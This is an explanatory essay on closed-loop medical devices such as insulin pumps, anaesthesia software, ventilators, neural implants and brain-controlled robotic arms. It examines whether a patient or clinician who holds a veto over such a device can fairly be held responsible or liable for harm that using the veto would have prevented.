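# Human veto over closed-loop medical devices: can supervision make a person accountable for harm?

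## What is a closed-loop medical device, and who can overrule it?

A closed-loop medical device measures something in the body and automatically adjusts its own action. The most familiar kind is the automated insulin pump, which takes a glucose reading every few minutes and raises or lowers the wearer's insulin without waiting for an instruction. Other devices control anaesthetic drugs, breathing support or heart rhythm, or respond to abnormal brain activity, and researchers have connected the brains of paralysed people to robotic arms. Most of these devices have a veto, which is any built-in way for a person to stop, interrupt or overrule them. The supervising person, who holds the veto and is expected to use it, may be a patient, a caregiver or a clinician. Some ethicists have argued that this person can be liable for harm that a timely veto would have prevented. Whether that is fair depends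 a good deal on what the device does, how fast it acts, and what happens to the patient when somebody stops it.

### How the loop works

*Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023), guidance for manufacturers from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), describes the parts of the loop. A sensor measures a quantity in the patient's body. A control algorithm compares the measurement with a target and calculates a change in treatment, and an actuator, such as a pump or a gas mixer, carries out the change. The patient's body is also part of the loop, because the sensor next measures its reaction to the treatment. Anything else that changes the measured quantity, such as a meal, a second drug or a change of posture, counts as a disturbance.

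Suppose a woman with type 1 diabetes, whose body makes little or no insulin, ate a bigger lunch than she estimated an hour ago. The lunch is the disturbance. A glucose sensor on her body detects the rise and sends its reading to the algorithm. In the pump described in Tandem Diabetes Care's *Tandem Mobi Now FDA Cleared*, the algorithm predicts her glucose 30 minutes ahead and increases the background flow of insulin if the prediction is too high. If the flow is already at its maximum and the prediction still exceeds 10 mmol/L, Tandem's Control-IQ software can add a separate correction dose, according to Cambridge University Hospitals' patient information. The pump, which is the actuator, pushes the insulin through a fine tube under her skin. Her glucose starts to fall after a delay, and a later sensor reading feeds the effect of the dose back to the algorithm. The tubeless pump system that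 MiniMed (2026) announced in November can make an adjustment every five minutes.

Insulin takes time to act, so an algorithm that used only the current glucose reading would keep adding insulin while earlier doses were still taking effect, and the woman's glucose would later drop too far. The FDA therefore suggests that manufacturers consider limiting the total insulin delivered, counting insulin the body has not yet responded to.

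In this example the woman would normally have counted the carbohydrates in her lunch and ordered a dose before eating. Engineers call a system that requires this step a hybrid closed loop. Newer products drop it. CamDiab's *Approval granted for the world's first, commercially available, fully closed-loop algorithm* (2026) announced European approval of software that needs neither carbohydrate counts nor mealtime doses, and Close Concerns' *mylife and CamDiab introduce CamAPS Liberty fully closed-loop feature* records its launch. The FDA has cleared a system from the company Diabeloop that lets users choose not to announce meals. PMLive reports that in trials, users' time in the target glucose range was between 3 and 6 percentage points lower when they made this choice. Dropping the step spares the patient a chore, but it also removes an occasion on which she would have looked at a proposed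 dose and accepted or refused it.

A brain-controlled prosthesis closes its loop through the user's eyes. It relies on a brain-computer interface (BCI), which turns recorded brain activity into commands for a device. Kellmeyer, Cochrane and colleagues (2016), in *The Effects of Closed-Loop Medical Devices on the Autonomy and Accountability*, describe the sequence: electrodes on the scalp or inside the skull record neural activity, an algorithm translates it into movements of a robotic arm, and the user watches the arm and corrects it. An insulin pump responds to a bodily measurement without anyone needing to intend anything, whereas the signal a BCI measures is the user's attempt to give a command. The user is patient, operator and supervisor at once. She can often see an error straight away because the hand goes somewhere she did not intend, but unless she has another way to stop it, her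 command to stop has to pass through the same algorithm that has just misinterpreted her brain activity.

### Who supervises which device

In hospitals the supervising person is a clinician, who sets a target and then watches. FDA's *Et Control* describes a typical case, a software feature that the agency approved in March 2022 for a GE anaesthesia machine. The anaesthetist sets target levels of oxygen and anaesthetic gas in the patient's exhaled breath, and the software measures every breath and adjusts the gas supply to reach them.

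Japan's regulator, the PMDA, reviewed a more ambitious system in its *Report on the Deliberation Results* (2022). Nihon Kohden's software runs the syringe pumps for a sedative, a painkiller and a muscle relaxant, using measurements of brain activity and muscle response. In a randomised trial that enrolled 123 patients, anaesthetists using the software kept all three effects at an appropriate level for 87% of the operation on average, against 65% for anaesthetists working in the usual way. The reviewers objected to the proposed name, "Robotic Anesthesia Software", because it could suggest that the product replaces anaesthetists. The final name includes the phrase "for Assisting Total Intravenous Anesthesia".

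Intensive care has also adopted closed-loop devices. Hamilton Medical sells a ventilator mode, INTELLiVENT-ASV, that continuously adjusts the volume of air per minute, the pressure left in the lungs after each breath and the oxygen concentration, based on targets and the patient's measurements. In its *INTELLiVENT-ASV brochure*, Hamilton Medical promises to turn the clinician from "a knob turner into a supervisor". *The Development of an Automated Fluid Infusion Management System to Prevent Hypotension* (2025) describes a trial that randomly assigned 79 surgical patients to automatic or manual fluid infusion to manage blood pressure, with readings every two and a half minutes.

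A person is in the loop if she knows what the device is doing and can affect it while it acts; otherwise she is out of the loop. Implants are harder to classify, because the patient may not know that the device is about to act. An implanted defibrillator monitors the heart and gives a shock when it detects a dangerous rhythm. Kellmeyer and colleagues cite observational studies in which up to 13% of wearers received unnecessary shocks after the algorithm misclassified their heartbeat. The wearer is out of the loop and has no control over these shocks.

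Citeline's *NeuroPace's RNS For Epilepsy Becomes First FDA-Approved Responsive Neurostimulator* describes a seizure implant that monitors brain activity and stimulates the brain to interrupt patterns that might lead to a seizure. An implant of this kind can work without notifying the patient. Kellmeyer and colleagues contrast that with a design that shows her a traffic light for seizure risk, so that she can get off her bicycle when the light turns red. The warning lets her limit the harm from a seizure, but it need not give her any control over the stimulation.

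| Device and example | Supervising person | Veto | How soon harm can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin delivery (Tandem Mobi, MiniMed Fit, CamAPS Liberty) | Patient, or a parent or other caregiver | Suspend insulin, switch off automation, decline a suggested dose | Under an hour if glucose falls too low; hours if insulin stops |
| Anaesthesia (Et Control, Nihon Kohden's software) | Anaesthetist | Return to manual control of gas or pumps | Minutes |
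| Ventilation (INTELLiVENT-ASV) | Intensive-care doctor or nurse | Change targets, switch to a conventional mode | Minutes without breathing support |
| Blood-pressure control (automated fluid infusion) | Anaesthetist or intensive-care clinician | Take over the infusion by hand | Minutes |
| Seizure and deep brain stimulators (NeuroPace RNS) | Neurology clinic; the patient if the device keeps her informed | Reprogramming at the clinic; little or none over a single pulse if the implant acts without notice | Seconds if a missed seizure strikes in traffic; slower for returning tremor |
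| Implanted defibrillator | Cardiology clinic | Reprogramming at the clinic; the patient has none over a single shock | At once for a false shock; minutes for a missed arrhythmia |
| BCI-driven robotic arm | User, with a caregiver or researcher nearby | Corrective command, or a separate stop switch where there is one | Seconds |

These times are order-of-magnitude estimates based on how each therapy works, and a frail patient will have less time. The length of the loop's cycle is another rough guide, since a controller has to keep pace with the process it controls. MiniMed's pump runs on a five-minute cycle, while the Chinese sedation system used in *Chronic Alcoholism and Propofol Demand* (2025) updates its brain-activity data every five seconds. Kellmeyer and colleagues thought in 2016 that the harm from a malfunctioning BCI would typically be a spilled drink or a misspelled word, and they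 expected the stakes to rise once people could steer large, mobile robots with one.

### What a veto does to the device

The word "veto" covers several different controls, which leave the patient in different states. The bluntest is an emergency stop, which ends the automatic action at once. The PMDA expects anaesthetists to stop Nihon Kohden's software immediately and operate the pumps by hand if they judge that it can no longer manage a patient. The regulator says this requires them to recognise that automatic control is failing, know what doses the patient has already had, and make the switch correctly.

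A user can suspend the therapy itself. On the Tandem Mobi pump, this stops all insulin at any time, cuts short any dose in progress and ends the automatic adjustments, according to Tandem Diabetes Care's *How to Stop and Resume insulin delivery on your Tandem Mobi pump*. Switching to a manual setting is less drastic, because treatment continues without the algorithm. When a user switches off the automation on a Tandem pump, the pump resumes a background rate programmed in advance, according to Tandem Diabetes Care's *How to Turn Control-IQ Technology On and Off*. Patients sometimes need to do this even when the device is working properly. The London hospital trust UCLH tells them to turn the automation off after injecting insulin with a pen, for as long as that insulin remains active, because the algorithm could otherwise add doses on top of insulin that the pump never delivered.

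Switching to manual control does not guarantee an independent human judgement, either. *Brain protective ventilation in acute brain injury patients* (2025) compared automated and conventional ventilation in the same patients, and always ran the conventional period first because earlier studies had shown that staff who switch from automated to conventional ventilation tend to copy the machine's settings.

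A person can also refuse a proposed action before it happens. On one Tandem Diabetes Care pump, the screen shows a calculated mealtime dose, which the user must confirm before the pump delivers it. Kellmeyer and colleagues suggest that users of BCI spelling programs could similarly authorise the final text. Refusal is probably the easiest veto to use well, since the device does not act until the person responds. But a person can refuse only the actions that the device presents for approval. Cambridge University Hospitals distinguishes corrections that the pump suggests and the user delivers from corrections that happen in the background. The patient would have to notice a background correction and intervene.

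The remaining option is fallback mode, the state a device enters when it detects a fault and stops automatic control. The device often switches by itself, though a clinician may also be able to select this mode. In an FDA example, a drug pump whose sensor comes loose alerts the user and continues at a predetermined rate. According to GE HealthCare, its anaesthesia machine can first respond to a problem by raising the gas flow to 6 litres a minute while automatic control continues. If the machine cannot resolve the problem, it switches to manual gas control and alerts the user. The anaesthetist must then take over the whole task, perhaps after an hour of not doing it.

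Fallback protects the patient only against faults that the device detects. University Hospitals of Morecambe Bay's *A Guide to Using the T-Slim Insulin Pump with Control IQ* warns families that when the tube under the skin stops working, there is often nothing to see and no alarm. The handover can also go wrong. GE Healthcare (2019) warned hospitals of a rare fault that arose if its machine left automatic control while the clinician had the gas flow paused. If the clinician then turned automatic control back on, the machine would deliver no anaesthetic, but the screen would still show the chosen setting and no immediate warning would appear. The clinician could still overrule the machine, but the display gave them no reason to.

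### When stopping is dangerous

A veto that stops the device does not always make the patient safe. Stopping a robotic arm that is moving towards someone's face prevents harm, but stopping a ventilator may leave the patient unable to breathe, and halting an anaesthetic in mid-operation risks waking the patient. A patient can go longer without insulin, but not indefinitely. The *Dexcom Tandem t Instructions Manual* tells users to check for ketones, acids that build up when the body lacks insulin, once glucose has stayed above 300 mg/dL for one to two hours. Users who find ketones are to inject insulin by syringe and turn the automation off for four hours.

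A patient who depends on the therapy needs a replacement when the device is stopped, so a veto is usable only if the supervising person has the skill and equipment to provide one. The FDA recognises this in its guidance by asking manufacturers to consider the user's reaction time and training when they design any fallback that relies on a human response.

### Responsibility, accountability and liability

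When a device causes harm, people who ask who was responsible may mean moral responsibility, accountability or liability. Moral responsibility means being a fitting target of blame or praise for an outcome. Accountability means being required to answer for the outcome and bear consequences for it. Liability means being legally required to compensate for harm or subject to punishment for it. All three often fall on the same person, which is why people don't distinguish them in everyday speech.

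A ventilator fault shows how a hospital can be accountable for an injury, and a manufacturer liable for it, when nobody is to blame. In 2025 Hamilton Medical wrote to customers about a defect in its Hamilton-C6 ventilator, which the FDA lists among its recalls. Separating the circuit boards during manufacture could damage them, and the damage might interrupt ventilation while a patient was on the machine. Suppose this happens and the patient is injured, even though a nurse starts ventilating by hand within seconds and the factory staff followed a procedure that any competent engineer would have approved at the time. It is then hard to find anyone who deserves blame. The hospital is still accountable. It has to explain the event to the family, investigate it and perhaps take its other machines out of use. The manufacturer may also be liable, if the country's law makes producers pay for defective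 products without proof of carelessness.

If an alarm had sounded, and the nurse had heard it and carried on with something else, it would be fair to blame her. Her employer would want an explanation, and a court might find her negligent. The argument that a veto makes its holder liable rests on the assumption that the supervising person is in roughly the same position as the nurse in this second case.

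## Why might a veto make its holder answerable for harm?

The argument comes from *Help, Hope, and Hype* (2017), a two-page *Science* article by Clausen, Fetz and colleagues about brain-controlled robots that do part of the work themselves. One of its co-authors, Surjo Soekadar, later described such a robot in *On The Verge of the Hybrid Mind* (2021), written with Chandler and colleagues. They had fitted a wheelchair with a robotic arm and a camera-guided control system. When the system detects that the user intends to grasp a water bottle, the arm reaches for the bottle and grips it without detailed guidance. It may then lift the bottle to the user's mouth, depending on later signals.

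Suppose that while reaching for the bottle, the arm knocks a cup of hot tea over a visitor. The user wanted a drink, and the software calculated the path. Clausen and colleagues point out that the source of an act is hard to identify when a robot interacts directly with a brain. But if the system has a veto, such as an eye movement that overrides the arm, they think the user could be liable for failing to use it, "just as a driver may be responsible for failing to apply brakes".

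### The argument in full

The article states this idea in a single sentence, which relies heavily on unstated assumptions in its comparison with driving. The full argument needs something like the following.

1. The device has a veto, and the supervising person knows how to operate it.
2. She had a duty to watch the device and to stop it if harm threatened (unstated).
3. She had a real chance to act: she could see the harm coming, and the veto would have worked in time (unstated).
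4. Using the veto would have prevented the harm or made it less serious (unstated).
5. She did not use it.
6. A person who neglects a duty to prevent harm, when she had a real chance to prevent it, can be liable for that harm.

Conclusion: the supervising person can be liable for the harm.

The unstated premises are easy to overlook because an ordinary driver satisfies all of them. The conclusion doesn't follow without a duty to act, and a passenger who sees a cyclist ahead and could reach the handbrake is not normally liable for leaving it alone. There is also no real chance to act if the robotic arm hits the cup before anyone could react. A veto can work perfectly and still come too late, as when a woman suspends her insulin pump after it has delivered too much. Blame is ordinarily fair only if a person knew enough and could have made a difference, and having a stop button doesn't guarantee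 either condition.

A manufacturer that adds a stop button therefore makes only the first premise true. Whether the user also has a duty to monitor the device depends on what she agreed to, what her clinic told her and what anyone could reasonably expect of her. Clausen and colleagues partly acknowledge this. They recommend a veto for every semi-autonomous system, but add that the safety, ethics and legality of using one depend on how reliable the veto signal is and when it can reduce the risk.

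The argument is attractive because it bases accountability on who could and should have stopped the arm. It therefore doesn't require separating the user's brain activity from the software's calculations to find out who moved the arm.

With many closed-loop devices, however, the person who fails to stop the device is also the person it injures. Wolkenstein, Jox and Friedrich (2018), in *Brain–Computer Interfaces*, note that the user of a BCI both operates the algorithm and experiences its results, and that the ethics change when a BCI-controlled wheelchair hits a bystander. The user of an insulin pump has the same dual role. A woman who harms only herself by missing a warning cannot owe herself compensation. If her veto matters legally, it is probably because the manufacturer uses it to resist her claim. The comparison with a driver fits an anaesthetist better, since the person at risk is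 somebody else.

### Blame for an earlier choice

Clausen and colleagues describe a second way a user could be accountable. She might use a robot that she cannot predict or control well where somebody could get hurt, for example to pick up a baby. According to the Wyss Center's statement on the article, *Who is responsible if a brain-controlled robot drops a baby?*, a user might be negligent if she picks up a baby with a robot that lacks a reliable control or override, but not if she uses it for something less risky. So a user might be answerable for starting a risky task with a robot that has no veto, as well as for failing to use a veto when there is one.

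This second kind of blame relies on tracing, which grounds responsibility for a harm in an earlier choice the person made while still in control. The user may be unable to stop the arm from letting go of the baby, but a minute earlier she could have asked someone else to lift the child. Clausen and colleagues compare her to a driver who has an epileptic seizure at the wheel. He cannot brake during the seizure, but he may be responsible for the crash if he knowingly failed to take his antiseizure medication properly. They cite an Ontario case, *Spillane v. Wasserman* (1992), and the theory of responsibility developed by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. For the user to be responsible, they say, the harm must have been reasonably foreseeable and she must have had cognitive control over the risky choice.

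Two other Canadian cases, both involving drivers who had seizures, show how much liability depends on the driver's earlier conduct. BC Injury Law's *Motorist Who Had Seizure At Fault For Crash* reports *Goronzy v. McDonald*, in which a driver had a seizure on a bridge and struck a taxi. The court held him solely liable because he had not taken prescribed medication and should not have been driving. Canadian Lawyer's *Defendant who caused collision after having seizure while driving found not negligent* describes a man with a brain tumour who lost his licence in 2016 and got it back after doctors judged him fit to drive. In July 2017 he had a seizure on a highway and hit several vehicles. The people he injured argued that he should have eliminated the risk by not driving. His estate answered that he had followed medical advice and taken his medication, and the court did not find him negligent.

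An insulin pump can raise the same issue. Suppose a woman injects insulin with a pen at bedtime and leaves the pump's automation on, against her clinic's instructions. The pump adds more insulin, and her glucose drops while she is asleep and unable to use the veto. The harm can still be traced to her choice at bedtime. If she had followed every instruction, there would be no such choice. Someone could point instead to her decision to wear the pump, but if her doctors recommended it, she is in the same position as the man whom doctors had cleared to drive.

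Tracing responsibility to an earlier time works whether or not the device has a veto, so the veto matters less than it first seems. Tracing also requires an actual fault at that earlier time. Otherwise, people would be responsible for every consequence of accepting treatment.

The article's remaining route to responsibility concerns the manufacturer, which has moral and legal responsibilities for how it designs, makes and markets a risky tool, including what it discloses about the risks. Clausen and colleagues say that legal systems usually tolerate some risk in a product but often expect reasonable steps to reduce it, such as educating users. They also suggest a data recorder, which could help a court tell malfunction from misuse. Nothing in their account makes these routes exclusive. A user's failure to stop the arm would not excuse a company that sold her an unreliable stop signal.

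### More information, more responsibility

A year earlier, Kellmeyer and colleagues had reached a similar position by asking what the patient knows. The woman in their example has a seizure implant with a display that works like a traffic light. If the light turns red and she stays on her bicycle, they think she may be morally and legally accountable for what happens. If the implant gives her no warning, it would be unreasonable to hold her accountable for the consequences of any particular seizure. She would keep only some responsibility for having consented to the implant.

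Kellmeyer and colleagues' clearest case of a patient who is out of the loop is the wearer of an implanted defibrillator. They conclude that she cannot be accountable for harm caused by a false shock, since she has no say in whether the device shocks her. If she is driving when it happens and hits a wall, the veto argument does not apply, because she had no veto. Tracing might still apply if her doctor had told her not to drive.

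They conclude from these cases that, in general, the more a patient is in the loop, the more responsible she is for the outcome. This is plausible if being in the loop includes both knowing what the device is doing and being able to affect it. Information alone doesn't increase her responsibility in the same way. A patient who gets a red light while strapped into a dentist's chair knows more than before but can do little about it. The cyclist can at least get off her bicycle, so she is accountable for riding on after a warning, much as she would be if she had felt the seizure coming.

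This also means that a design decision can move responsibility from one party to another. A company that adds a warning light gives the patient more autonomy and, on this view, a new way to be at fault. Some patients may not want that trade-off. Kellmeyer and colleagues cite interviews in which people with epilepsy said their acceptance of a closed-loop system depended on whether it disrupted their daily routines. A patient who finds the warnings disruptive might prefer to leave the decision to the device. It would be odd to call that choice irresponsible if the device decides better than she would.

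### The gap that the veto is meant to close

Kellmeyer and colleagues ask who would end up in court if an implant missed a seizure while the patient was out of the loop: the patient, the programmer, the company or the regulator that approved the device. They worry that responsibility could be so widely shared that nobody is accountable. Philosophers call it a responsibility gap when an automated system causes harm and nobody seems fairly responsible for that harm.

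The standard account, Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), starts from the usual way of dividing responsibility for machines. The operator is responsible for what she does with a machine that works as its manual specifies, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't work that way. A man who burns down his house with a normal candle is to blame, but if the candle explodes, its maker is. Responsibility is divided according to control, because the operator can learn from the manual what to expect and decide how to act.

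Sometimes an accident is nobody's fault. Matthias imagines a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with a 20-minute radio delay, and loses it in a hole. We would not blame him, and society would absorb the cost. Matthias then gives the vehicle software that learns from the terrain it has crossed, and the vehicle falls into a hole again. The technician gave no command that caused the fall. The programmer can reply that the learning method was sound and that the vehicle acted on experience it gathered after landing. Neither had enough control to be fairly blamed, and Matthias expected such cases to become more common as machines kept learning during use.

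A veto could be a remedy because it gives a person some control, but Matthias had already explained why supervision might fail. A human cannot supervise a machine that has better information than she does, or one that handles too many variables too quickly for her to follow. In a footnote on software that diagnoses lung cancer where no pathologist is available, he considers having an expert check every result, and replies that nobody would need the machine if there were enough experts to do that.

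This is a serious difficulty for medical devices, but it doesn't affect them all equally. An anaesthetist can understand a falling blood pressure without knowing how the software calculated its last dose. Some closed-loop devices also use a fixed algorithm that doesn't learn in use. Their makers can test how they will behave, so the case for a responsibility gap is much weaker. The difficulty is greatest when a device is useful because it notices or does something that its supervisor can't. A defibrillator, for example, can decide to deliver a shock faster than a person could decide to veto it.

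Other writers deny that there is much of a responsibility gap. The research project INTERFACES summarises a 2018 article in which the legal scholar Christoph Bublitz and three colleagues applied general legal principles, mainly from European civil law, to typical uses of BCIs. They concluded that users will usually be responsible, even when a computer controls the harmful event and even when it relies on self-learning algorithms. Deploying a machine that may foreseeably behave in unforeseeable ways is enough for negligence or recklessness. According to the review *Understanding the Ethical Issues of Brain-Computer Interfaces (BCIs)*, Bublitz and colleagues also count failing to prevent harmful effects as a separate ground of liability, which is in substance the veto argument.

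Bublitz and colleagues rely mainly on tracing, which bases responsibility for a later event on an earlier choice, and they apply it broadly. They argue that once a user knows her device can surprise her, the surprises are in a sense foreseeable, so she is responsible for them when she chooses to switch it on. Applied strictly, this would make a patient responsible for almost anything her device does after she has read the safety leaflet. Bublitz and colleagues seem aware of this problem, because they suggest reconsidering negligence for BCIs that restore lost abilities. For compensation, they favour strict liability, which requires payment without proof of fault.

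Strict liability shows that the two sides are partly talking about different things. Matthias treats moral responsibility and liability together for most purposes, but a law can make someone pay for the spilled tea without settling whether anybody deserves blame, as with the defective ventilator. Such a law can close a gap in liability and still leave a gap in moral responsibility. That may be acceptable, and Matthias himself mentions taxes and insurance as ways to spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault. If the aim is compensation, it doesn't require finding a patient who should have pressed a button.

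The review *Ethical aspects of brain computer interfaces* records that some ethicists who want only small changes to the law also liken a BCI user to a parent answering for a child or an owner answering for a dog. A dog is in some ways a better comparison than a car, since it moves on its own and its owner's job is to restrain it. But people choose to own dogs, while a paralysed person may have no way to pick up a cup without a BCI. Other writers in the review treat an unintended action as a flaw in the device.

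Opinion surveys favour the first group. The review cites a survey of BCI researchers in which most respondents held users responsible for actions they carried out with the device. An editorial, *Understanding Technology, Changing the World*, reports strong support for the same view in a German survey by Schmid, Friedrich and colleagues, but adds that BCI users themselves tend to deny responsibility for unsuccessful or harmful actions. An interview study, *What is it like to use a BCI?*, suggests an explanation other than self-interest. Users' feeling of having caused an action went along with seeing the device do what they had in mind, so they had less reason to feel that they had done anything when it did something else. These findings don't settle whether blaming users is fair, but they show that the people who would hold the veto may see their role differently from the people who would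 judge them.

### Can you be responsible for a movement you never made?

Later philosophical work has mostly asked whether a BCI-driven movement is the user's own action. In *Doing Things with Thoughts*, Steinert and colleagues (2018) distinguish between control over starting a movement, guiding it, and stopping it. They expect future BCIs to predict what a user wants and begin the movement without a command. Such a design might leave the user able only to stop the movement. They ask whether a movement that the user neither started nor guided is her action simply because she could have stopped it, and they compare it with the gear changes that an experienced driver makes without thinking.

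The comparison with an experienced driver is only partly helpful. She changes gear without thinking because she once learned to do it deliberately, and she decided to make the journey. An algorithm's wrong prediction may not correspond to anything the user decided.

*Brain-Computer Interfaces and the Translation of Thought into Action* (2020) is more sceptical, arguing that behaviour through present BCIs does not meet the conditions for intentional physical action. Mehta (2025), in *Brain-Computer Interface tool use and the Contemplation Conundrum*, attributes the problem to the imagining that many BCIs depend on. Her main example is Noland Arbaugh, the first recipient of a Neuralink brain implant, who moved a cursor by imagining it move. Normally an intention leads directly to a bodily movement, but with this kind of BCI it leads to an act of imagination, which the device turns into an effect.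 A person weighing up two chess moves may imagine both, and the device may carry out the one she was going to reject. Mehta argues that the result can be voluntary, because the person was deliberately using the device, but still unintentional.

The veto argument can hold despite these philosophical doubts. A driver who drifts out of her lane while thinking about dinner is negligent even though she did not intend to drift. Her omission is negligent if she should have been watching and could have corrected the drift. Similarly, the user of a robotic arm might be liable for failing to stop a movement that was not her own action. But the doubts do affect whether she had a real chance to stop it. If the arm moves in response to a thought she was only entertaining, she may notice the movement no sooner than anyone else in the room.

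She is also exposed to a kind of bad luck that other people escape. Most of us can imagine hitting someone during an argument without moving our arms. In *When Thinking is Doing*, Rainey, Maslen and Savulescu (2020) describe a man called Bob whose robotic arm moves when he vividly imagines a movement. Bob punches someone in a heated argument and says he did not mean to. We would dismiss that excuse from a man using his own arm, but Bob may have imagined the punch involuntarily, or the device may have misread him. *Two Problems of Moral Luck for Brain-Computer Interfaces* warns that people who depend on BCIs may seem to deserve more blame and punishment than others because of factors beyond their control, and looks for a way to avoid that conclusion. A veto would give Bob some protection if it reliably caught stray movements. If it did not, his accusers could also blame him for failing to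 stop the punch.

### How far is the supervising person like a driver?

Clausen and colleagues support the move from a missed veto to liability only by comparing the veto holder to a driver, so the two have to be fairly similar. The comparison is worth checking feature by feature.

Licensed drivers have passed a test and, by taking a car onto a public road, accepted a duty to the people around them. An anaesthetist has done something comparable by qualifying and taking charge of a patient. But nobody has to pass a public examination to wear an insulin pump, and a parent who supervises a child's pump may have been forced into the role by a diagnosis the week before.

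Training affects what it is fair to criticise. Rainey and colleagues say that a trained driver who fails to brake smoothly or correct a bad gear change has neglected something she knew how to do. An untrained driver doesn't deserve that detailed criticism, but he is responsible for choosing to drive. A poorly trained patient fits neither case well, because a clinic gave her the device. Rainey and colleagues also suggest that even a practised BCI user may be closer to the untrained driver, because learning to trigger the device doesn't give her control over everything that follows. They imagine a car that drives itself once started and leaves the person only the steering. They doubt that we could call this driving, or judge the person as we would someone who could brake.

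A person supervising a device may also get less practice than a driver. A driver may brake dozens of times on the way to work, so the movement is well practised when a child runs into the road. The supervisor uses her veto when automatic control is unsuitable or goes wrong, which may be rare with a good device. An anaesthetist who also manages patients by hand at least keeps up the underlying skill, but a patient who has forgotten how she used to calculate her insulin doses may be unable to do so when she needs to.

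A driver can usually see a hazard, such as a cyclist, through the windscreen even if the dashboard fails. The user of a robotic arm can likewise see the arm and the cup. An insulin pump's wearer mostly sees a glucose reading from the same sensor that the algorithm relies on. If the sensor is wrong, she may not notice the error unless she feels ill or tests her blood separately.

A pump wearer may be more like a driving instructor with a second brake pedal than like a driver. Both supervise steering done by someone or something else and intervene only when it goes wrong. But the instructor has trained for that job, can see the road, and stops supervising when the lesson ends, while the wearer supervises day and night and is asleep for about a third of that time.

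The last difference is the freedom not to drive. Someone who knows he is unsafe at the wheel can often take the bus, so it seems fair to blame him for driving anyway. Rainey and colleagues build their account of BCI responsibility around this point. They notice that a user with partial control seems less responsible for what her device does, but if she knows her control is partial, using the device at all can look reckless. They resolve this tension by asking why she uses it. Nina depends on a brain-controlled wheelchair in daily life, while Rick could walk but enjoys the technology. If each accidentally runs into a bystander, Rick is more to blame, because he had no need to take the risk.

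According to Rainey and colleagues, Nina may be responsible if she ignored the chance of a collision, but she is blameless if she saw the bystander and could not correct the chair's course, or if the BCI malfunctioned. They are less sure about a case in which she misses the bystander because controlling the chair takes up all her attention, and they suggest more or better training. That case is awkward for the veto argument because Nina is supposed to operate the chair and supervise it at once, and operating it leaves her too little attention to supervise.

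They propose extending the idea of "reasonable adjustment" from employment law. When a disabled person can act only through a BCI, others should take that into account before blaming her, as they would make allowances for someone who walks slowly in a hurrying crowd. Soekadar and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the *Science* article, agree that a strong medical need can make it reasonable to take some risk. But they add that devices that act on the brain might weaken the user's attention or self-control in unforeseen ways, and so impair her ability to supervise them.

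Medical need is a good defence for a patient accused of wrongly switching the device on, but a weaker one if she is accused of failing to stop it. If Nina sees a child in front of her wheelchair and has a working stop switch and plenty of time to press it, her need for the wheelchair does not explain why she kept going.

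## When is it fair to blame someone for not using a veto?

Nina has no excuse in that last case because she could see the child, could stop the wheelchair and had time to do it. If the child had run out from behind a parked van, or the stop switch had come loose without her knowing, most of us would hesitate to blame her. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) turn this judgement into a list of conditions. They wrote about human oversight of high-risk AI systems in general, partly because the EU AI Act requires it, but the conditions apply to closed-loop medical devices with little change.

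### What a supervisor needs

Sterz and colleagues treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight, and ask what a person needs in order to reduce it.

It is fair to blame a supervisor for not using a veto only if she has causal power, the ability to make a real difference to what the device does or to its effects. A mere observer lacks this power, as does someone with only "pseudo-options", such as a broken stop button or a job in which everyone ignores her interventions. An unattractive option is still a real one, so an anaesthetist who dreads interrupting the surgeon has causal power.

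She also needs epistemic access, which means knowing enough to see that action is needed and which action would help. Her knowledge can be incomplete, as long as she can tell, for example, that a patient is waking and knows how to deepen the anaesthetic.

Self-control, in this account, is the ability to decide on any of the available actions and carry it out. A seizure, drugs or severe lack of sleep can remove it. So can a job so uneventful that a normal person cannot help letting her mind wander. Speed alone does not remove it. Sterz and colleagues would normally attribute self-control to someone who slams the stop button by reflex milliseconds before a factory robot hits a worker.

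The last condition is fitting intentions. The supervisor has to want to do the job properly, which means reducing risk while giving due weight to other people's interests.

The first three conditions match a common philosophical account of moral responsibility, which requires a causal connection to the outcome, enough knowledge, and control over one's own conduct. Sterz and colleagues therefore hold that a supervisor is morally responsible for reducing a risk if and only if she meets all three. If she also has the will to do the job, she is effective, which they summarize as "Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions."

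It follows that if a supervisor could not have been effective because she lacked causal power, epistemic access or self-control, she is not responsible at that moment for failing to prevent the harm. A hospital can't consistently say that its nurses had no way of spotting a ventilator fault and also blame the nurse on duty for missing it. But a supervisor remains responsible if her supervision fails because she doesn't care.

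Real cases will often be less clear, because the conditions can be partly met. A nurse may have only a few seconds to read a cluttered screen, which gives her some chance to intervene, but not an adequate one. Sterz and colleagues say that the right threshold depends on the setting, but they don't specify it. They also allow several people to be responsible for the same risk. If the hospital's managers knew about the cluttered screen and could have replaced it, they can be to blame even if the nurse is too.

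Carelessness is harder to fit into the scheme. A nurse who spends ten minutes on her phone does not know that her patient's breathing is failing. On a literal reading of the definition, she lacks epistemic access and so is not responsible, which can't be right. The obvious fix is to count what she could easily have found out as something she had access to, or to blame her for picking up the phone. Sterz and colleagues meet the same problem with automation bias, the tendency to believe an automated system without checking it. They say it reduces epistemic access, and that the carelessness people develop when a machine is reliable might count as a failure of self-control or of intentions. The difference matters because only a failure of intentions leaves the supervisor responsible.

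### Whose job was it?

The four conditions describe what a person is able and willing to do, but not what she owes anyone. An anaesthetist visiting from another hospital who notices a wrong dose in the operating theatre is like the passenger who could reach the handbrake. She should speak up, as anyone should, but if she doesn't, she hasn't neglected a duty to supervise, because she never had one.

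Kleinig's *Criminal Liability for Failures to Act* explains that Anglo-American criminal law similarly punishes a failure to act only if the person already had a legal duty to act. Without such a duty, it is not a crime even to walk past a drowning child one could easily save. According to CLIC, a Hong Kong legal information service, a duty can arise when someone voluntarily takes responsibility for another person's safety, as a hospital does for an emergency patient.

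A person who accepts this responsibility needs to know what it involves. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked computer scientists and psychologists to oversee an AI system that had graded student tests. Each participant had 20 minutes for two exercises of 41 answers each, or about 15 seconds an answer. They knew only that university rules required a human to check the grades, and had to work out an approach for themselves. Many checked every answer, which they found frustrating and ineffective. Afterwards, one of the participants' main requests was for a clear understanding of their role and responsibilities.

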